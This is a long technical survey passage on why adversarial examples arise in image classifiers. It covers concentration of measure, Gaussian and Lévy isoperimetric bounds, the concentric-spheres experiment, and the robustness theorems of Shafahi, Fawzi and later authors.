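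Suppose, for example, that the errors are all the points more than 6σ from the original image in one direction. The noise has a length of 55σ spread over 3,072 directions, so its component in that one direction is typically about σ. It exceeds 6σ in about one noisy copy in a billion. An adversary who knows the direction can put the whole change into it.

### Why half-spaces are the best case

The error set in this example is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. For half-spaces, the Gaussian inequality becomes an equality. Every other error set with the same p has a smaller median distance from the noisy copies. Here are four error sets that each contain 1% of the noisy copies in 3,072 dimensions:

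| Error set | Median distance from a noisy copy | Distance from the original image |
|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 2.33σ | 2.33σ |
| Two half-spaces on opposite sides | 1.90σ | 2.58σ |
| Everything more than 57.1σ from the original | 1.65σ | 57.1σ |
| A thin flat band through the original | 0.66σ | 0 |

When a set expands slightly, it gains a thin layer along its boundary. It therefore grows slowest when its boundary passes through as little probability as possible, which for a given p means a single flat boundary. Splitting the errors into two half-spaces moves each half-space farther out but adds a second boundary, and a typical noisy copy ends up closer to one of the two boundaries than it would be to the single one.

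The half-space result is closely related to Lévy's. As N grows, the first n coordinates of a random point on a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions behave more and more like independent standard Gaussian variables, and the extremal caps in Lévy's inequality turn into half-spaces.

The distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors become rarer. The largest possible median distance is 2.33σ at an error rate of 1%, 4.75σ at one in a million and 6σ at one in a billion. The original image is about 55σ from a noisy copy, and for the median distance to the nearest error to be that large, the error rate would have to be about 10^−669 or lower.

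### The concentric spheres experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied an artificial task with an exactly known input distribution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018, originally titled *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is drawn with equal probability from one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network must identify which sphere it came from. A classifier that only checked whether an input's length exceeded 1.15 would never make a mistake, and every input would lie 0.15 from its decision boundary.

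The team trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. They then drew 10 million new points from each sphere, and the network labelled all 20 million correctly. This puts the error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence, but does not show that it is zero.

To search for errors, the team moved a point in small steps that increased the network's loss. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original length, which kept it on the same sphere and left its correct label unchanged. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. The search can miss closer errors, so the true average may be below 0.18.

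The errors were hard to see in most views of the network. On a random two-dimensional slice, the decision boundary ran almost midway between the spheres. On a slice through two directions found by the search, the network mislabelled the entire outer circle. When the team repeated the training in 10 to 90 dimensions, the search found no errors in the final networks, though it may have missed some. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7.

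Gilmer and colleagues also proved a theorem for this task. If a network mislabels a share μ(E) of the inner sphere, and this share is at most half, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ^(−1)(1 − μ(E)) / √n

Lévy's inequality implies that, among error sets of the same measure, a spherical cap has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere. Each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap of measure μ(E) begins at a height of about Φ^(−1)(1 − μ(E))/√n above the equator. Most points lie close to the equator, so this height is roughly their distance from the cap. The team found that this approximation closely matched sampled distances to caps.

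In 500 dimensions, if the error rate is 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million, roughly 6,000 times lower. The first network classified 10 million points on the inner sphere correctly, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 in 10 million. If errors at that rate formed a cap, it would be 0.22 away on average. The measured distance was 0.18, so this network's errors were somewhat closer than its error rate required.

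The team then trained 60 networks with three architectures and five training set sizes. The largest network had 29 million parameters. At several stages of training, they estimated each network's error rate from a million random points and the average distance to an error from 100 searches. The distances were all close to the theoretical maximum. This comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, which made too few errors to detect with a million points.

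One of the architectures shows how an error rate can be tiny without being zero. This network squares the outputs of its hidden neurons and adds them up, so its decision depends on a weighted sum of the 500 squared coordinates of the rotated input. It makes no errors if and only if all 500 weights lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When the team trained it on an unlimited supply of new points, every weight ended up in this range, so the error set was empty.

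With only a million training examples, most of the weights fell outside the range. The paper's text gives 325 wrong weights and an estimated error rate of 10^−20, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10^−11. At either rate, random testing would almost never reveal an error. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the effects of weights that are too high and too low largely cancel. But an adversary can shift the point's length towards the coordinates with the worst weights.

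Later work confirmed that robust classifiers for this task can be built from data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. Points on the inner sphere, about √2 apart, form one large cluster, while points on the outer sphere, about 1.84 apart, stay isolated. The resulting features support a robust classifier. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) turns an accurate classifier into one with a guaranteed margin, although on the concentric spheres this margin is smaller than the isoperimetric inequality allows.

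### The same argument in any concentrated space

Caps and half-spaces give the sharpest distances, but the argument works without knowing which sets grow least. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a version that uses only the concentration function α(b), the most that can remain uncovered when half of the space expands by b. Their theorem has two steps:

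- If the error set E has measure greater than α(b₁), then more than half of all inputs lie within b₁ of an error.
- At least 1 − α(b₂) of all inputs then lie within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

The first step shows by contradiction that more than half of the inputs lie within b₁ of an error. Suppose at most half did, and let S be the set of the rest. S would then hold at least half the measure, so its b₁-expansion would miss at most α(b₁) of the space. The error set is larger than that, so at least one error would lie within b₁ of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S, whose points are all farther than b₁ from every error. The second step applies the definition of α to the expanded error set, which now holds more than half the measure.

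On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, with errors on 1% of inputs, this argument shows that half of the inputs lie within 0.052 of an error and 99% lie within 0.104. The exact distances for a cap are about 0.042 and 0.084, so the more general proof overestimates them by about a quarter. But it applies to any set E, so the theorem holds for any rule and any network that breaks the rule often enough.

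The paper lists many spaces to which the theorem applies. In a "normal Lévy family", the concentration function is at most k₁ exp(−k₂b²n), where the constants k₁ and k₂ don't depend on the dimension n. Examples include spheres, Gaussian distributions, the unit cube and the group of rotations, with distances scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses the isoperimetric inequality for the rotation group to show that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of image network with random weights.

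In a normal Lévy family, if the error rate is p, all but a share γ of inputs lie within any distance greater than

(√ln(k₁/p) + √ln(k₁/γ)) / √(k₂n)

of an error. The theorem as printed puts both logarithms under a single square root, but the proof gives the sum of two roots. The difference matters for exact figures. For the sphere with 1% errors, the printed formula would place 99% of inputs within 0.073 of an error, which is impossible if the errors form a cap. Either way, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for fixed p and γ.

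These results show that nearby errors exist, but not that an attacker can find them efficiently. Mahloujifar and colleagues left that question open for most spaces. For product distributions, in which the coordinates are independent, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that run in polynomial time as long as the error rate shrinks no faster than some power of 1/n.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied concentration to training data by treating a training set as a single point and measuring the distance between two sets by the number of examples that differ. Suppose a deterministic training procedure uses 10,000 examples, and 1% of random training sets produce a network that mislabels a particular test image. An attacker who sees the training set can raise that share to 99% by replacing at most 304 examples with other, correctly labelled ones.

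### From errors in noise to errors near the original image

The Gaussian inequality concerns the distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, whereas an adversarial example usually starts from a clean image. In the table of error sets, a network that fails only on inputs more than 57.1σ from the original mislabels 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is then 1.65σ from an error, while the original image is 57.1σ from the nearest one. An error rate in noise therefore doesn't by itself imply an adversarial example near the clean image.

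For a linear classifier, the error set is a half-space. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at rate p, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly σΦ^(−1)(1 − p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In an example from Ford and colleagues, σ is 0.1 and the error rate is 1%. The nearest error is 0.23 away, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than worst-case changes by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

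In 2019, Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow the linear formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the error nearest to the clean image. They used networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy images, and one was trained on adversarial examples. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicted.

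The formula can give a good estimate of the distance to one kind of error even when another kind is much closer. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" when the noise had σ = 0.08. The formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, almost eight times closer.

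Ford and colleagues also compared networks directly with the isoperimetric bound. They took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the nearest error to each copy. For all five networks, the median distances were already close to the largest that the bound allowed given the networks' error rates in noise. These networks could therefore become much more robust on noisy inputs only by making fewer errors in noise. Reducing those errors is difficult in practice. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

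An adversarially trained network for MNIST digits was a clear exception to the link between accuracy under noise and resistance to small changes. It resisted small changes to clean images much better than an ordinary network did, but it was less accurate under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 (78.2% versus 96.9%). Ford and colleagues explain that this network appears to use a threshold to convert pixels to near black or white, so its error set doesn't resemble a half-space.

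### When noise reveals no errors

If a network makes errors in noise, there must be errors close to its noisy inputs. But errors close to a network's inputs don't imply that it makes errors in noise, as the 2013 digit experiment by Szegedy and colleagues showed. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured this in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, using networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random changes, with lengths up to a fixed multiple of the smallest successful attack.

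| Maximum length of random change | Attackable test images that failed at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% |
| 5 times the attack | 2.57% |
| 10 times the attack | 40.57% |

Sutton and colleagues explain the low failure rates with a theorem about flat boundaries. If a flat decision boundary is at distance d from an image, and the random change comes uniformly from a ball of radius r around it, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

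½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For r = 10d and n = 3,072, this is about 1 in 10 million. These results are consistent with those of Ford and colleagues, whose linear formula implies that noise must be about 24 times as long as the smallest attack for 1% of noisy copies to fail. Sutton and colleagues tested changes only up to 10 times as long as the smallest attack, so even a linear network would almost never have failed.

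If the boundary were flat, random changes 10 times as long as the attack's should cause a failure on at most about 1 in 5,000 images, even with 2,000 tries per image. The networks failed on 40.57% of images. Either the boundaries around many images were not flat, or the attack often missed a closer error, so that the random changes were more than 10 times as long as the distance to the nearest error.

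Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved robustness to small adversarial changes, but in experiments by Sutton and colleagues, training with large random changes reduced accuracy substantially and did little to stop attacks. Some methods, such as randomised smoothing, turn a network's accuracy in noise into a guaranteed margin, but the guarantee applies to a modified classifier that averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of the input.

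### What the theorems assume

Three conditions have to hold before any of these theorems implies that most inputs have an adversarial example.

**The input measure must be concentrated.** Noisy copies of a single image and points on a sphere meet this condition by construction, but photographs and handwritten digits may not. Gilmer and colleagues showed that for MNIST digits, error rate alone doesn't force errors to be close. They made an error set by cutting off 1% of the digits with a flat surface perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a test digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error found was only 1.3. For an adversarially trained network with a 1.4% error rate, the estimated distance was 5.0.

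MNIST digits vary mostly along about 100 of their 784 directions, so errors can lie far from most digits. This could not happen on a sphere with that many dimensions, where the points vary equally in every direction. Bastounis and colleagues still call current theory a plausible high-level explanation for why real classifiers fail, but they acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation.

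The theorem about nearby errors has consequences only if the error set is neither empty nor exponentially small. It has none for the network with squared neurons and unlimited training data, which made no errors. Testing can't establish that a network is error-free, because a sample of any realistic size looks the same whether the error rate is zero or 10^−20. Some theorems do apply to error-free classifiers, but they concern the distance to an input with a different label.

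**The distance must match what people regard as a small change.** With noise of σ = 0.1, a distance of 6σ is 0.6. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this changes each value by about 0.011, or less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps, which is very hard to see. The result is much less striking for product distributions when distance is the number of changed coordinates. Suppose the 3,072 values of an image were independent and the network erred on 1% of such images. By the concentration bound, changing at most 169 values would be enough to turn 99% of images into errors. That is only 5.5% of the values, but changing each from 0 to 1 would move the image by an ℓ2 distance of 13, more than half the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

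## The assumption that each class is spread out

Even when a classifier makes no mistakes, nearly every input can be close to one it labels differently, as the example of the two hemispheres showed. Shafahi and colleagues proved a general version of this result that holds for any classifier, accurate or not. They assume that the inputs of each class are spread over enough of the space, rather than that the classifier makes errors.

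For an input of class c, they count any point within ε of it that the classifier gives a label other than c as an adversarial example, even if that label is correct. This amounts to using the rule "outputs the label c" for inputs of class c, so the error set contains every point that gets another label. At most one label can cover more than half of the space, so for every other label the error set has at least half the measure, as the concentration theorems require.

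### The theorem on the sphere

Suppose the inputs of class c lie on a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. The density ceiling U is the largest value of the class's probability density, relative to the uniform density. It is 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole sphere, at least 2 for a class that fits inside half of it, and infinite for a class that lies on a curve. The proof has four steps:

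1. Let R be the region that the classifier labels c, and suppose that R covers at most half of the sphere.
2. The complement of R then covers at least half. By Lévy's inequality, its ε-expansion misses at most (π/8)^(1/2) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
3. An input of class c is safe only if it lies in the part that the expansion misses. Anywhere else, it either has the wrong label already or is within ε of a point with another label.
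4. The class puts at most U times as much probability on a region as the uniform measure does. The safe share of the class is therefore at most U(π/8)^(1/2) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of R or on how the classifier works. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the safe share is at most U × 1.3 × 10^−7, so the bound is informative as long as the density ceiling U is no more than about 7 million.

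Some limit on U is necessary. Suppose a class consists of all points more than 0.1 from the southern hemisphere. These points fill about 1.5 × 10^−8 of the sphere, so U is about 67 million. A classifier that divides the sphere at the equator labels every point in this class correctly, and each is more than 0.1 from any point with the other label.

### Images in a cube

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, where the shape that grows least depends on its volume and on ε. Shafahi and colleagues get around this by taking n independent standard Gaussian numbers and applying the Gaussian distribution function Φ to each one. The results are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so they form an image of random static.

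The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Two Gaussian points that are √(2π)ε apart, about 2.5ε, therefore end up at most ε apart in the cube. A set that fills half of the cube comes from a set with half of the Gaussian measure, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that expanding the Gaussian set by √(2π)ε leaves at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)ε) uncovered. Using a standard estimate for this tail and multiplying by U gives, for ℓ2 distance,

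P(mislabelled or within ε of another label) ≥ 1 − U exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published theorem has exp(−2πε²) instead. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this a typo and derive the corrected exponent from the original proof. A tail estimate at the end of that proof is missing a factor of one half in its exponent. The printed formula is false in high dimensions. For example, images with an average brightness below 0.5 fill half of the cube. For n = 3,072, expanding that set by a distance of 2 leaves about 2 parts in a trillion uncovered, but the printed formula allows at most 1 part in a trillion.

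For U = 1 and ε = 1, the corrected bound shows that at least 99.3% of points are mislabelled or within distance 1 of another label. A class with U = 1 fills the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that gives its label to at most half of the cube must mislabel at least half of the class. Perfect classification therefore requires a larger U. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, U is 2 for both, and at least 98.6% of correctly labelled points are within distance 1 of the other label.

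The bound tolerates very little departure from uniformity. At ε = 1, it gives no information once U exceeds about 145. A class spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube reaches that ceiling when each of its 3,072 coordinates loses 0.16% of its range. Larger distances allow more shrinkage:

| ℓ2 distance ε | Change per value if spread evenly, in steps out of 255 | Largest useful density ceiling | Equivalent shrinkage of each coordinate's range |
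|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 7 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 145 | 0.16% |
| 1.74 | 8 | about 150,000 | 0.39% |
| 10 | 46 | about 10^138 | 9.8% |

More dimensions don't fix this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rewrite the bound in terms of the mean squared change per coordinate, γ = ε²/n, which turns the exponential into exp(−πγn). If U stays bounded as n grows, the bound approaches 1 for any fixed γ. But if a class's range shrinks by a fixed percentage in every coordinate, U also grows exponentially with n. For a change of 8 steps out of 255, U grows faster than the exponential term shrinks once the shrinkage per coordinate exceeds about 0.31%. They find that real image classes are far more localised than this threshold requires.

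### When the bound fails but the conclusion holds

A class can be unsafe even when the bound for it is uninformative. The theorem gives no information when applied directly to the earlier class that fills a cube with sides 0.16% shorter than the full cube's. If the two cubes share the corner at the origin, multiplying every coordinate by 0.9984 turns a random point of the full cube into a random point of the smaller one and moves it by at most 0.09. By the bound with U = 1, at least 98.7% of points in the full cube are within 0.91 of another label. At least 98.7% of the class is therefore mislabelled or within 1 of another label.

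A different class with a similar density ceiling can be safe. Suppose one class consists of images whose average brightness is above 0.518, and another of those whose average is below 0.482. Each fills about 0.027% of the cube, so U is about 3,800. A classifier that divides images at an average of 0.5 labels every member of both classes correctly, and changing any of these labels requires an ℓ2 change of more than 1 to the image.

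The classes in the second example lie on opposite sides of the cube, whereas the slightly shrunken class still reaches almost everywhere. The density ceiling doesn't capture this difference, because it measures how tightly a class's probability is packed, not how far the class is from other classes.

### Other distances

For ℓ∞, which measures the largest change in any coordinate, the cube bound is almost useless. The formula is the same as for ℓ2, because ℓ∞ distance is never greater than ℓ2 distance. But an ℓ∞ change of 1 can turn any image into any other, so only much smaller values of ε are interesting. At ε = 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1.

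The ℓ∞ bound is weak because of the geometry of the cube. Suppose a classifier divides the cube according to whether one particular value is above or below 0.5. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can change the label only if that value is within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true in about 6% of the cube. Changing the other 3,071 values doesn't help. An ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 in every coordinate, can use the whole budget on that one value. Shafahi and colleagues note that sets like this nearly match their ℓ∞ bound, so it can't be improved much in general.

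The bound improves for labels that cover little of the cube. With 1,000 labels, as in ImageNet, at least one covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class is spread evenly over a region of that size, U is 1,000. A sharper form of the theorem then shows that at least 23% of the class is mislabelled or within ℓ∞ distance 8/255 of an input with another label.

On the sphere, the guarantee for ℓ∞ is much stronger. The theorem uses distance along the surface, which is never less than the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance, so the same ε works for all three. But in 3,072 dimensions, a typical coordinate on this sphere is only about 0.018. An ℓ∞ change of 0.1 is more than five times that, so it isn't small in the way that 8/255 is small for a pixel.

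Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate bound for ℓ0, the number of values changed. At least a fraction 1 − 2U exp(−ε²/n) of the class is mislabelled or can reach another label by changing at most ε values. For U = 1 and n = 3,072, changing 128 values (about 4%) is enough for 99% of the class.

They also give a weaker condition under which at least one member of a class has an adversarial example. For ℓ2, the class needs to occupy at least ½ exp(−πε²) of the cube, or about 1 part in 27,000 for ε = 1.74. When ε = √n, a class that contains a smaller cube with sides of 0.043 is large enough in high dimensions, but the result is trivial because no two points in the full cube are more than √n apart, the length of its longest diagonal.

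### Choosing the wrong label

An attacker may want one particular label instead of any wrong one. The region with that label may fill much less than half of the cube, so when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case, they used the same two-step argument that handles small error sets.

If the target label covers at least a share V of the cube, an initial distance of √(ln(1/V)/π) is enough to reach it from half of the points. For a label covering a tenth of the cube, this distance is about 0.86, and reaching the label from 99% of a class with U = 1 takes a total distance of about 2.1. The initial distance doesn't depend on n, while the distance between typical images grows with √n. For a fixed mean squared change per coordinate, the extra distance needed to choose the label therefore becomes negligible as n grows. This result depends on the density ceiling just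 as the original does.

### Ways out of the bound

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several reasons these guarantees might not apply to a classifier. The most important is that real images may lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the cube. Such a surface has no volume, so U is infinite and the bound gives no information.

They reply by adding a small random number to every pixel value, which gives the class a positive volume, so the theorem applies to the noisy images. If a small adversarial change gives a noisy image another label, the original is also close to an image with that label, at a distance no greater than the length of the noise plus the length of the change.

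The reply works in principle, but the resulting distances are very large. For example, a class could consist of a single CIFAR-10 image with each value shifted independently by up to 8/255 in either direction. This noise moves the image by only about 1. The noisy images fill a box with sides of 0.063, whose volume is about 10^−3694, so U is about 10^3694. The bound becomes informative only when the adversarial change is longer than about 52, which is close to the cube's longest diagonal of 55.4. Letting 100 of the coordinates vary over their full range reduces the required distance only to about 51.

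More noise would lower U, but the table above shows that at an adversarial distance of 1.74, the noisy class would have to be almost as spread out as uniform static. The theorem therefore applies to any class with positive volume, but positive volume alone does not make the theorem useful.

A classifier could also answer "don't know" over most of the cube and use its ordinary labels only in small regions around real images. An attacker can still push an image into the "don't know" region, so the rule "gives the correct label" remains hard to satisfy with a margin. The theorem gives no such limit for the rule "never gives a wrong label", because answering "don't know" satisfies it. Which rule matters depends on whether refusing to answer is acceptable.

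Shafahi and colleagues also point out that nearby adversarial examples may be computationally hard to find, for instance because the classifier's output is flat around the image or because the attacker can't see how the classifier works. This difficulty would protect the classifier in practice without changing its reliable fraction. Compressing images before classifying them might also help, if this doesn't reduce accuracy or greatly increase U.

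They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but this limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and how distance is measured.

### Moving the assumption to a generator

Low-dimensional data are less of a problem for a theorem in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). The theorem assumes that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. In the simplest case, smooth means that the generator has a Lipschitz constant L.

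Each label that a classifier gives to images also divides up the latent vectors. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, the latent vectors with any other label have at least half of the Gaussian measure. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, most latent vectors are then a short step from one that produces a differently labelled image. The generator turns that step into an image change at most L times as long. The result is

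P(another label within η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²))

where η is the distance between images. At η = 2L, the bound is about 83%. Fawzi and colleagues also give a sharper form, which for ten equally common labels raises this to 99.5%.

This theorem doesn't require a ceiling on density. The generated images may lie on a surface with no volume, because the concentration comes from the latent vectors and a smooth function preserves it. Shafahi and colleagues' method of turning Gaussian noise into static is a generator of this kind, with L about 0.4. Fawzi and colleagues in effect allow much more general functions, replacing the assumption that pixels are spread out with the assumption that the generator doesn't stretch distances too much.

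How small a change of 2L is depends on the length of a typical image, which is about √d if we rescale images to have the same average length as latent vectors. An adversarial change is then relatively small when L is much less than √d. A large d does not guarantee this, because a generator with more latent dimensions may also have a larger L. In their survey, Bastounis and colleagues list the theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, but not the one by Fawzi and colleagues, as making arbitrarily small adversarial changes inevitable in the limit of high dimension.

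Robustness also depends on the shape of the classifier's boundary in latent space. For two equally common labels, a single flat boundary is the most robust, as with the half-spaces in Gaussian noise. Fawzi and colleagues compare this with a checkerboard that alternates between two labels in unit-sized cells. For d = 100, a latent step of 0.05 can change the label of about 4% of points with the flat boundary and more than 99% with the checkerboard.

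### Images that the generator cannot produce

The adversarial examples in the theorem are images that the generator can produce. The same limit on robustness applies when an attacker may use any image, because the attacker then has more options. Fawzi and colleagues showed that these extra options needn't help the attacker much. A classifier can first replace each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce and then label that image. If fooling the original classifier with generated images takes a change of at least r, fooling the modified one with any image takes a change of at least r/2.

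The theorem also covers imperfect generators. Let δ be the 1-Wasserstein distance between generated and real images, which is the average distance we would have to move the generated images to match the distribution of real ones. For ten equally common labels, the average distance from a real image to another label is at most about 0.47L + δ. Using δ handles the slightly shrunken cube much better than using a density ceiling, because δ depends on how far the images move, not how tightly they are packed. It also gives some information about data with no volume, as long as the generated images lie close to the data.

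Under the same assumptions, accurate classifiers share adversarial examples. If no label is too common and two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ′ of generated images, then for all but a fraction √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)) + 2δ′ of those images, some change of length at most η fools both classifiers at once.

### The limit for a trained generator

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for a generator trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 latent dimensions. According to the bound, for at least 25% of generated images, any classifier changes its label within a distance of 10% of the typical image length. They then attacked three networks and measured the distance within which 25% of images changed label:

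| Network | Error rate | Using only generated images | Using any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The distances are percentages of the typical image length. Even the adversarially trained network failed at changes 50 times smaller than the bound allows, and the ordinary networks failed at changes more than 400 times smaller. The theorem therefore does not explain most of these networks' fragility. For photographs of house numbers, the bound was 36% of the image length, and the networks failed at 0.4% to 1.4%.

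In latent space, the bound for the same 25% of points was 1.6% of the typical length of a latent vector. The relative distance was therefore about six times larger for CIFAR-10 images than for latent vectors. At that ratio, the latent step of 2 that reaches another label from 99.5% of points would correspond to a change longer than the image vector. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the generator's smoothness is too pessimistic, so the true limit may be lower.

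The theorem holds for any classifier, including human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes to photographs don't fool people, natural images can't come from a very smooth generator with a very large number of latent dimensions. They add that a generator with 100 latent dimensions is consistent with human robustness, because the distances in the bound are still large.

### Whether the generator should be smooth

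In a report that NIPS (2018) published with the paper, one referee objected that a smooth generator must produce images between classes. If two latent vectors produce the faces of two real people, the vectors between them produce faces that could belong to either. A Gaussian distribution makes these intermediate vectors likely. The theorem's adversarial examples may then be near ambiguous images that don't occur in real data.

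*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection precise by using the same isoperimetric inequality to study what smooth generators can produce. Suppose real images form two equally common classes at least a distance D apart. No generator with a finite Lipschitz constant can reproduce them exactly, and one with a Lipschitz constant of D/2 must assign at least 34 percentage points too much or too little probability to some region.

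For a generator with L = D/2 and a classifier with two equally common labels, Fawzi and colleagues' theorem implies that at least 68% of generated images are within D/2 of an input that gets the other label. But if the classifier assigns each input to the nearer class, it labels every real image correctly, and every real image is at least D/2 from any input that gets the other label. The apparent vulnerability comes from images the generator adds between the classes. Assuming a small L therefore comes close to assuming that the classes aren't well separated, and the theorem's conclusion depends largely on that assumption.

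A generator can need to be very steep even when the classes overlap slightly. For two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ, Salmona and colleagues proved that L must be at least σ exp(D²/(8σ²)), where D is now the distance between their centres. This lower bound is about 90σ at D = 6σ and about 270,000σ at D = 10σ.

Salmona and colleagues trained three kinds of generator on two well-separated clusters of numbers. A variational autoencoder, which is trained to compress data and reconstruct it, produced many values between the clusters. A generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce outputs that a second network can't distinguish from real data, left out parts of the clusters. Both of these generators apply their network only once. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it over many steps, reproduced both clusters without filling the gap,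 and its network had a relatively small Lipschitz constant. They explain that applying the network repeatedly probably makes the whole process much steeper than any one step.

Recent theory is consistent with this explanation. Diffusion and related flow-matching models can generate an image by moving a point of noise along a velocity field from time 0 to time 1. If the field has Lipschitz constant K(t) at time t, the process stretches distances by a factor of at most the exponential of the integral of K(t). The general bound in *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (2026) allows K(t) to grow like 1/(1 − t) near the end, which would make the integral infinite. Under stronger assumptions about the data, the growth is often slow enough for the integral to be finite. These are upper limits, so they allow extreme stretching but don't show that it happens. *Understanding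 Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026), which studies generators of robot actions, argues that separating distinct groups of outputs requires extreme stretching in the last steps.

So a modern generator's realistic images are not evidence that L is small. Salmona and colleagues wrote that it was still an open problem whether natural images form well-separated groups. They suggest that older generators' success with photographs of faces may mean that faces, at least, don't form such groups.

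One can also use a separate generator for each class, so that no smooth path has to connect a cat to a truck. Fawzi and colleagues regard such a system as a non-smooth generator, which their theorem doesn't cover. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, proved a bound for this case that limits only classifiers that make errors. If a classifier mislabels 5% of each class and ε equals the generators' Lipschitz constant, it can be robustly correct on at most about 74% of images. On generated digits and ImageNet-style photographs, even the most robust networks of the time fell far short of the theoretical limit.

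## Whether real data leave room for a robust classifier

The limits that Shafahi, Fawzi and their colleagues proved depend on assumptions about the data, and nobody has shown that photographs meet those assumptions. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) therefore asked the reverse question of what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists.

### What a robust classifier requires

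In their setting, inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and an adversary can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. Suppose a classifier still gives the correct label after any such move on at least a share 1 − δ of inputs. They prove that at least one class then has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a set with volume at most

C exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that receives that class's label. Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

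The proof shrinks a region instead of expanding it. Let A be the region with the class's label, and let its core be the points whose entire surrounding ball of radius ε lies inside A. An input of this class is safe only if it is in the core, so the core must hold at least 1 − δ of the class. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality then limits the core's volume. It concerns the set E + F, which contains every sum of a point in E and a point in F:

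Vol(E + F)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(E)^(1/n) + Vol(F)^(1/n)

Let E be the core and F a ball of radius ε. Their sum still fits inside A, and the ball's term is ε times the nth root of the unit ball's volume, which is at least ε Vol(A)^(1/n). Rearranging gives

Vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)^n Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) Vol(A)

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the core fills at most about 10^−133 of the region.

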